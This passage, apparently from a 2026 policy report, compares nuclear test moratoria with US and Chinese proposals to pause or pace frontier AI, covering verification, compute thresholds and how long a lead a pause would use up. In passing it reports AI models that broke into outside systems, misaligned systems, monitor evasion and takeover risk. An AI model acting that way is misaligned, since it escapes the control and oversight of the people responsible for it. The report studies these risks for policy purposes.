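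Dmitry Stefanovich argues in the annex that the moratorium nevertheless slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat. He finds no significant Russian deployment between 2019 and mid-2025. He does not count the Oreshnik missile that Russia launched in November 2024, which he describes as a test under battle conditions, and he dates its first deployment to December 2025, in Belarus. He also acknowledges that Russia may have lacked the industrial capacity to build the missiles, in which case the moratorium restrained very little while it lasted.

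Other cases suggest that moratoria can work without existing trust. India and Pakistan have kept their parallel nuclear test halts for 28 years without trusting each other. The three nuclear powers of 1958 stopped testing for almost three years at the height of the Cold War. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev responded to Kennedy's speech within days.

In all of these halts, each side could largely check the other's compliance for itself and could abandon the halt if the other cheated. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union went further by destroying warheads, which they could not undo and which nobody else could count. The Soviet military seems not to have believed Nixon at all when he gave up biological weapons, which a state can hide in a laboratory. Trust probably matters much less for a test halt than for restraint that is hard to see or hard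 to undo.

The evidence that private notice helps is weaker. Bush gave less warning in 1991 than Gorbachev had in 1985. Nixon seems to have given Moscow none in 1969, yet Soviet diplomats still moved towards the American position on a treaty. Putin sent his letters seven months after his public announcement. Bush also talked to Gorbachev, who could ask questions. Bidgood and Revill's advice to talk first is sensible because doing so has almost no downside, but the length of notice does not explain who got a response.

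### How far the test halts still hold

Moscow has held no acknowledged nuclear test since October 1990, and Washington none since September 1992. The present dispute began on 29 October 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the order was confusing because the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests warheads. Some people thought Trump meant missiles. On 5 November, Putin said Russia did not intend to depart from its obligations under the test ban treaty but would respond if the United States or another party carried out a full nuclear test, as Taisiya Zakharova (2026) recalled in *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*.

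The United States accuses Russia and China of very small secret tests. The most specific accusation is about an event at Lop Nur, China's test site, in June 2020. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2026), which maintains American warheads, calls it a "decoupled" test, meaning that China set off the device in a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reached the surrounding rock. The seismic data are inconclusive, and nobody has independently confirmed the accusations, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). On 30 September 2026 the agency set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect such tests.

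By September 2026 the Trump administration had taken no steps that year to resume nuclear explosions, but the Arms Control Association believed the White House was still exploring its options. Russia has withdrawn its ratification of the test ban treaty. In November its envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that testing might resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would respond if it did, according to m24.ru's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026).

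Both moratoria therefore still hold for any explosion large enough for outsiders to identify, and no government has openly resumed testing. Nobody outside Russia can be certain whether it has also stopped tests at very low yields. The treaty would allow short-notice inspections, but it is not in force because nine of the states that must ratify it have not. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who then ran the American warhead agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China take radiation detectors to each other's subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material without starting a chain reaction.

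After 33 years of parallel restraint, an ambiguous tremor at one test site was enough to put the American halt in doubt. That record had evidently built little confidence that the other side was following the same rule. Trump's phrase suggests that American restraint depends on believing that rivals are also holding back, even though the United States benefits from the halt whether or not they conduct small underground tests.

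### Whether the rival has to share the fear

Gorbachev halted nuclear tests in 1985 to show peaceful intentions. Bush in 1991 was responding to the danger that warheads might escape control, and Harris in 2022 to the danger of orbital debris. A rival that fears the same physical danger has a reason to stop even if it still distrusts the state that stopped first.

The best evidence comes from within the 1991 exchange, because relations, leaders and method of announcement were the same for every item on Bush's list. Gorbachev matched the cuts to ground-launched tactical weapons, which worried both governments, but refused to give up land-based missiles with several warheads, which mainly worried Washington. The comparison is imperfect because Moscow also valued those missiles much more than the tactical weapons. Still, good relations were not enough to get the Soviet government to make a cut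 that mainly addressed American worries.

Russia and China shared the American fear of debris, which threatened their spacecraft too, but neither joined the moratorium on destructive anti-satellite missile tests that the United States declared in 2022. Both governments cared more about American missile defence and about who set the terms. Neither has destroyed a satellite since, and each may be holding back for its own reasons while refusing to make a pledge that Washington drafted.

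Rivals do not always need to share a fear to stop the same activity. People in Kazakhstan wanted nuclear testing to stop because underground tests leaked radiation. When Clinton extended the American halt, he said that new tests would encourage other countries to test and hurt efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Neither country had to accept the other's reason. A rival needs its own reason to stop, and that reason must outweigh what it would gain by continuing. It can be a shared danger, public protest, a shortage of money or an existing lead.

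Cases in which restraint created the fear are much harder to find. US analysts believed that Moscow already treated warhead security as a top priority before Bush spoke. China had seen in its own 2007 test how a missile strike fills an orbit with debris. Nixon warned in 1969 that biological weapons could have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", but Soviet leaders went on to build the world's largest programme.

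## How Washington and Beijing read proposals to slow AI in 2026

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had halted or slowed AI development as state policy. American companies had delayed some of their own work, and the US government had temporarily kept some finished models off the market. Far more people had called for restraint than had practised it, and both governments responded mainly to these calls.

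### What American companies and officials held back

The first restrictions were on releasing models. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic, and kept them off the market for weeks. It also got OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes these steps as part of a secret licensing system that the Trump administration built within a few months, despite its dislike of regulation.

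Both steps limited who could use a finished model but didn't stop the companies from training the next one, so they probably did little to reduce the US lead. Export controls were also a poor way to signal restraint to Beijing, because Washington uses them to keep advanced chips from China. A Chinese official could easily have seen the June withdrawal as another case of the US withholding technology from foreigners.

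In July OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had broken into outside systems. Each company paused training on its new models, then largely restarted it after strengthening its safeguards. These pauses came closer to a moratorium than anything the government had done, because they stopped development itself. But the companies had a fault to repair, and even a reckless developer might have paused to fix it.

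Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Yang (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, for the Chinese technology site DoNews, that the start had moved from November to January 2027 and that Anthropic was transferring more than 100 employees from core research to safety work.

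According to Amodei, no security incident forced Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, which makes it more informative than the July halts. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But other research can continue during such a delay, so Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of progress.

| Step in 2026 | Who decided | What stopped |
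|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Mythos and Fable, June | US government | Access to two finished models, for weeks |
| Controlled release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, by agreement with the government | Wide release of one finished model |
| Training halts after the July incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic | Training of new models, briefly |
| Delayed pretraining, announced in November | Anthropic | Start of its next model, for at least six weeks |

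### The calls for a slower pace

In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter to the US government. IFP, an American think tank, reads the letter as making three claims: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that automating it would pose serious risks, and that building the option to "pace" it is a good way to deal with those risks. The signatories wanted Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They did not ask for an immediate halt or define the mechanisms.

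*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines "pacing" as moderating when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI systems above a set level of capability. That could mean anything from a modest delay to a total halt.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic said that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote of coordinating to slow future development as needed. Both companies supported a slowdown that their competitors would join. The word "lawful" matters in practice because American antitrust law may prevent competitors from agreeing to slow down together.

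On 12 September Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons, both of them fears about the technology itself: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and one of the July incidents had shown what a group of misaligned systems might do if it were more capable. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan had three steps:

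- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself unilaterally only to the first step, admitting evaluators. Evaluators would make a later slowdown easier to check, but admitting them does not require a company to slow down. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. OpenAI thus offered almost at once to match its rival's unilateral step, but the step required little sacrifice from either company.

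Amodei has stated more than one condition for a pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believed it could be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe differently, he wrote, "we would stop".

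On 6 December, according to Yang, Amodei said that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that he would support a truly global and verifiable pause. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) specifies that this would have to include China. Amodei thought such a pause very unlikely, especially a lasting one, but worth attempting. He preferred a worldwide slowdown through measures such as national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs (EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, 2026).

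The first statement, that Anthropic would stop alone if it lost confidence that it could build AI safely, is hard to reconcile with the second, that it should not stop alone. Amodei may mean that the second applies only while that confidence lasts, but a rival trying to predict Anthropic's behaviour would have to guess.

Amodei suggests that the legislation he proposes require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on its own. The difference may reflect how long a company thinks it can wait when its competitors are free to continue.

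In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This is the closest proposal to the moratoria that governments have declared on weapons tests, and no government has adopted it.

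### Washington's refusal to pause

On 8 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the AI talks with China, publicly rejected a pause. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He spoke four days before Amodei's first essay and six days before China's foreign ministry commented on the American calls for a slowdown. As far as the public record shows, Beijing had not yet refused anything, so Bessent was predicting what it would do.

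The Center for American Progress sees two possible readings of Bessent's remark. He may have opposed a pause only because he expected China to refuse, in which case Chinese cooperation could change his mind. Or he may have opposed one whatever China did, as Reagan opposed a halt to nuclear tests regardless of what Gorbachev intended by halting Soviet tests.

On 15 September Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Leicht and Singer (2026), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, judged in a mid-September interview, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, that Trump was not interested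 in pacing AI development and that Congress was unlikely to act in time.

Bessent and Johnson both assumed that China would keep developing AI at full speed after an American halt. Dodge makes the same assumption about nuclear weapons, arguing that rivals pursue their own ends whatever Washington does. The assumption may be right about AI, but neither Bessent nor Johnson offered evidence of how Beijing would respond.

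### What the two governments agreed to discuss

The administration was more interested in warnings about accidents. On 20 September, in New York, Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

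Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, visited Washington later that week, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese State Council called it AI. The White House had said the two leaders agreed on Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

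Neither government's statement on the dialogue mentioned slowing AI development, and neither did the bulletin in *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Three days after the visit ended, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

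In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

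Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Just before the meeting, Washington had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). At the meeting, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

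None of this commits either country to develop AI more slowly, but it could help if one of them later decided to. An incident channel would let a government explain a halt privately before announcing it, as Bidgood and Revill advise, and shared methods of testing models would help each side judge whether the danger that worried the other was real.

### What Chinese officials said

On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded to the American calls for a slowdown by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI, and that all parties should promote its open and inclusive development. Scott Singer, one of the two Carnegie researchers, took this as a rejection of slowing down, driven partly by fierce opposition to American containment of China's economy. He thought Beijing's position might change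 if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Xi has described the danger in terms closer to Amodei's. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing promotes, he said that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". He made the same point in Washington in September, and in Shenzhen he urged the United States and China to work together on AI security risks. Some experts took the first speech as a hint that Beijing might restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, if they caused security problems. Xi did not announce such a restriction, which would be a real sacrifice because these models are central to China's AI strategy.

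Xi's remarks show that he accepts the risk in principle, but not that any American restraint persuaded him of it. They also don't make clear what he means by control. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited by the Center for American Progress, has noted that the Chinese have many different definitions of losing control of AI.

The think tank suspects that the Communist Party worries less about Chinese companies, which it believes it can manage, than about an American company rushing out a dangerous model under commercial pressure. If so, Beijing has good reason to welcome an American halt but much less reason to copy it, even if it shares the fear that led to it, because the American halt would remove most of the danger Beijing sees.

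Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many observers took as a statement of Beijing's conditions, though it fell somewhere between official policy and commentary. The broadcaster set out two principles. The first was to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. The second was that if the United States wanted to discuss rules, it had to "prove that the rules are equally effective against its own companies". The broadcaster singled out Anthropic and suggested that Washington investigate its own companies and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models.

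The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has largely met the second demand. The federal government had restricted American models while exempting Chinese open-weight ones, state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The Center overlooks how little of this a Chinese official could check, since the federal rules were secret and the audits were more than a year away and depended on one state's law.

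### Chinese suspicions of containment

On 16 September the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, published a harsher interpretation. The Chinese experts quoted in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, thought that Amodei and the officials who opposed him both wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

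These readings are commentary and do not bind the Chinese government, but they had some basis in what Amodei wrote. He claimed that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China. In a separate paper, Anthropic had argued that safety talks with China would be most likely to succeed if the United States first secured its advantage in computing power. Readers in Beijing could find both a request for cooperation and a plan to keep China behind in the same texts.

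Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown is a poor signal of his motives. By his own account it would leave the US lead intact, so a government that cared only about dominance could support it as readily as one that feared AI. American officials in 1985 likewise suspected Moscow of trying to freeze a competition while it was ahead. Amodei's fear may still be sincere, because a company that thinks AI is dangerous could want both a slower pace and a weaker rival.

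Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down. Anthropic did in November, by at least six weeks, which counts against the strongest version of his claim. The slowdown is weaker evidence against his broader view that American companies want others to slow down more than they want to do it themselves.

Chinese sources that took the concern as sincere are much harder to find. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher quoted in the Global Times, wanted the major economies to coordinate on AI's challenges, but he saw the American debate as zero-sum thinking. Yang's report for DoNews comes closest, since it connected Amodei's statement of 6 December to Anthropic's actual delay and did not suggest a hidden motive. But a neutral news item is weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe.

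Helen Toner, who heads the research centre CSET, thinks Americans could influence China simply by showing honestly what they observe in their systems and how they are responding. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a technical briefing on one of the July incidents and letting Chinese officials ask questions. The officials could then assess the danger for themselves, even if they distrusted the Americans warning them.

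### Whether there is anything for a rival to match

No state has yet made a significant sacrifice by unilaterally halting AI development, so rivals have had no such halt to respond to. The US government held back finished models under rules it would not publish and did not publicly ask China to do the same. China has not announced a halt either.

The companies did stop some development, but they cannot commit their country. Anton Leicht, the other Carnegie researcher, warned that a single major developer outside the consensus would leave almost as much risk as before. The same problem weakens a company's delay as a signal to Beijing. If a competitor in California used Anthropic's six-week delay to catch up, the most advanced American AI would be about as capable as without it, and China would have seen no American sacrifice.

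Yang says that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on a global system for regulating AI safety. Tong Zhao recommended a similar approach after China and Russia rejected the American anti-satellite pledge, but he wanted countries in the Global South to lead it. Beijing may see a British proposal as an American one.

Beijing's rejection in September is weak evidence for Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause. China's foreign ministry was responding to American executives who wanted to keep their country's lead, and the American government had itself refused to stop.

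## What a unilateral AI pause would cost and what it could prove

Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from far away, so American analysts could tell whether Gorbachev was keeping to his halt. An AI training run gives off no comparable signal. A data centre looks much the same from orbit whether its chips are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions, so a rival would need to know what the chips were doing to judge whether a pause was real.

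The table compares the three moratoria with the most demanding kind of AI pause, in which the US government stops all American training and research meant to make AI more capable.

| Feature | Soviet test halt, 1985 | US tactical nuclear cuts, 1991 | US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | US AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the rival see it? | Yes, except for very small explosions | Partly: ships and bases, but not warhead numbers | Yes, because a test leaves debris | Poorly without inspectors |
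| Could the state reverse it unnoticed? | Only with very small tests | Yes, with stored warheads | No | Yes, perhaps for months |
| Cost each month | Growing delay to new weapons | Little after the first cuts | Almost none | About a month of lead if the rival keeps its pace, and idle or diverted chips |
| Must private firms comply? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Civilian value of the activity | Very little | None | None | Very large |

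### Whether a rival could check

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state could not reliably hide a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. The project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. But existing data centres would still stand during a pause, so seeing them would not show whether the work had stopped. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025) expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips to check how they were being used.

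Civilian uses of AI make a pause harder to detect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates a slowdown in which a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on improving AI from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Its chips would be as busy as before, so satellite images would probably show no difference. A government could make the pause easier to see by switching the chips off, but hospitals, businesses and the army would then lose AI they already use.

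In a paper published in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because military and civilian AI are often the same system, so checking one exposes the secrets of the other. Nuclear technology is more specialized, and outsiders can observe its infrastructure.

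A government could also end an AI pause quietly. The first explosion would have revealed that the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing, but Beijing might not learn that the United States had resumed training until a new model went on sale. In this respect, an AI pause is most like Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, which the Soviet military seems never to have believed.

Private ownership adds a difficulty that none of the three moratoria faced. Leicht and Singer point out that AI companies have not agreed on what a slower pace would mean. It could mean limiting what models can do, how much computing power companies use, or how a company divides its resources between research and customers. Once a standard was chosen, the government would have to make it binding.

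A halt would also be expensive for the companies. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $3 billion a month. If the company divided its computing power as in Larsen and Dean's example, a full halt would free up about $2 billion of capacity each month. Anthropic could sell some of that capacity to customers, so it would lose less than the full $2 billion.

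### Why a limit on computing power can miss progress

Many proposals would limit the number of arithmetic operations a company may use to train a model, because operations need chips and inspectors can count chips. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that.

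Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in ability, because companies keep finding better training methods. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, with lower values being better. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

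Kaplan's figures show how much that stage can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan warned that limiting only pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, with its own safety risks.

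A country could therefore promise to train nothing above 10²⁶ operations, keep the promise and go on improving its AI. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had already fallen outside regulation because the rules relied on this threshold alone. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

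In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, since smaller clusters may already be dangerous. Another user replied that Kaplan's claim was only about most models, and that the most capable ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. A threshold might therefore still cover the most capable models for now, but a rival could not treat compliance with it as proof that progress had stopped.

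### How much lead a pause uses up

Let *L* be the American lead in months, *P* the length of the pause in months, and *s* China's speed during the pause relative to its speed before. Then:

*lead after the pause = L − s × P*

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put China's best downloadable model about three months behind the best public American one on 3 December. If the United States paused for six months and China kept its old pace (*s* = 1), the American lead would be 3 − 1 × 6 = −3 months, so China would end up three months ahead. If China slowed to half speed (*s* = 0.5), the lead would be 3 − 0.5 × 6 = 0, and the two countries would be level.

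In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a longer estimate of the American lead in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with the best closed models. With a seven-month lead, the United States would still be one month ahead after the same six-month pause if China kept its pace, and four months ahead if China slowed by half.

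| China's speed during a six-month US pause | Lead left, starting from 3 months | Lead left, starting from 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| China stops too (*s* = 0) | 3 | 7 |
| Half its earlier speed (*s* = 0.5) | 0 | 4 |
| Unchanged (*s* = 1) | −3 | 1 |
| Half as fast again (*s* = 1.5) | −6 | −2 |

Washington could pause for up to *L* divided by *s* without putting China ahead. If China's pace did not change, that would give Beijing three to seven months to respond. Gorbachev waited 19 months for Reagan to match his halt in nuclear testing, without success. Osgood's advice to persist through a long silence is therefore much harder to follow in AI, where the first mover may lose its lead before the other side's slow bureaucracy decides how to respond.

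A pause by the United States alone would prevent anyone from building a more capable system only until China reached the level at which the United States stopped. After that, China would have the world's most advanced AI and would still be improving it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a unilateral US pause might gain around six months.

### What the estimates of the lead leave out

Raschka matches each downloadable model with the first public closed model that scored as high. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, that was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which reached the same level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. Twenty-nine days after the release, the gap had grown to 93 days only because time had passed. It will shrink again when a better Chinese model appears.

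This method covers only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so the true lead could be longer or shorter than three months.

The measured gap also depends on the test. From January 2026 to its latest update, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index of ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put downloadable models 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may measure the lead better. The longer lead on those tests would also make a pause look safer than Raschka's figure does.

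The amount of progress made in a month also varies. Epoch AI reported that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two, so a month's lead now covers far more ability than it once did. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Raschka measures how long ago American companies passed China's present level. China would need longer than that to reach the present American level if its companies have been improving more slowly than American ones.

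China's speed during a pause is even harder to predict. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A chip shortage limits how much China could speed up, but it would not slow China below its current pace.

An American pause could slow China if Chinese companies learn from American models, because they would have no new ones to copy. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. But She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, observed that Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared after American companies had strengthened their defences against copying. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, credits the previous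 version's gains to its own designs. So *s* might fall below 1 during an American pause, but planners would be rash to count on 0.5.

The cost of a pause also depends on what happens to a country that loses its lead. In the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, James Fearon argues that even a state with huge advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. It could not be sure of destroying the rival's weapons in a first strike, because the rival has decoys, backup systems and other means of delivery. On this view, falling three months behind would hurt American business and influence but would not endanger the country's survival. But if superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, as advocates of a race assume, falling behind briefly at the wrong moment might be irreversible.

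### Ways to pause

A government does not have to stop everything at once. Other kinds of pause use up less of the American lead, and most would also reveal less to China about American fears.

| Form | Cost | Visibility | What it would show about fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training halt | Highest: *s* months of lead per month | Poor without inspectors | Most, if the rival can verify it |
| Short fixed-term halt | Limited by its length | Very poor | Little, unless it interrupts an active project |
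| Halt above a capability threshold | None until a model reaches the threshold, then high | Depends on trusted evaluators | Which ability the state fears |
| Cap on research computing | Part of the lead | Depends on auditors | Some fear, if the cap is tight |
| Withholding release | Lost sales, but little or no lead | High | Fear of misuse or theft more than of the technology itself |

A full halt needs a definition of what has to stop. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for use in limits on computing power. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let a company relabel research as safety work or product development. They accept that no definition can perfectly identify the work that ends up improving AI. A suspicious rival could therefore always point to something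 that American companies were still doing.

A short halt is the safest kind for the country that tries it, since six weeks would shorten its lead over China by at most six weeks if China kept its old pace. But companies don't release a major model every six weeks, so a rival might not be able to tell the halt from an ordinary gap between projects. The halt would be more persuasive if outsiders knew beforehand that a training run was due to start and could confirm that it had not.

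Pachocki's proposal is a threshold of the third kind. Companies would adopt "common limits" on their models and promise not to cross each one until they could better understand and monitor AI. Anthropic prefers to judge models by several things together, including how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new AI they do themselves. A country that stopped at such a threshold would show its rival exactly what it considered dangerous, and the rival could then check whether its own models were approaching the same point. But until a model reaches the threshold, the promise requires no sacrifice and is no more credible than any other promise.

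Larsen and Dean propose a cap on research computing. Companies would disclose how they use their chips, independent auditors would check the figures, and no more than 15% of computing power could go to improving AI. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They doubt that this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

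A cap slows progress by less than it cuts research computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. Cutting the computing share from 64% to 19%, as in Larsen and Dean's illustration, gives:

*(19 ÷ 64)^0.45 ≈ 0.58*

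Progress would continue at about 58% of its former speed if researchers worked as hard as before and the companies bought no more chips. If the two countries had been advancing equally fast and China kept its pace, the United States would lose about 2.5 months of its lead in six months (0.42 × 6). That would use up most of a three-month lead. Companies are adding chips quickly, however, so a cap set as a share of the total would slow them less over time.

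Withholding release is the easiest step to observe, because customers notice at once when a product is missing. But the pausing side can keep training while rivals can't learn from the unreleased model, so that side may even extend its lead. Beijing could also see the step as a way to deny China technology, as with the June withdrawal of Mythos and Fable.

How much a pause proves depends on what the state thought it was risking. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. A government that paused anyway would have to fear its own system more than that, or fear China less, and the two would look the same to Beijing. A smaller American lead makes it less plausible that the United States paused because it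 thought China was far behind. A pause with a three-month lead would therefore be stronger evidence that it feared its own system than a pause with a seven-month lead, but it would also be much more dangerous if China did not respond.

### The case for moving first

The best argument for a unilateral pause is that both countries may want to stop but neither trusts the other to do so. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Each country would rather hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by racing whatever the other does.

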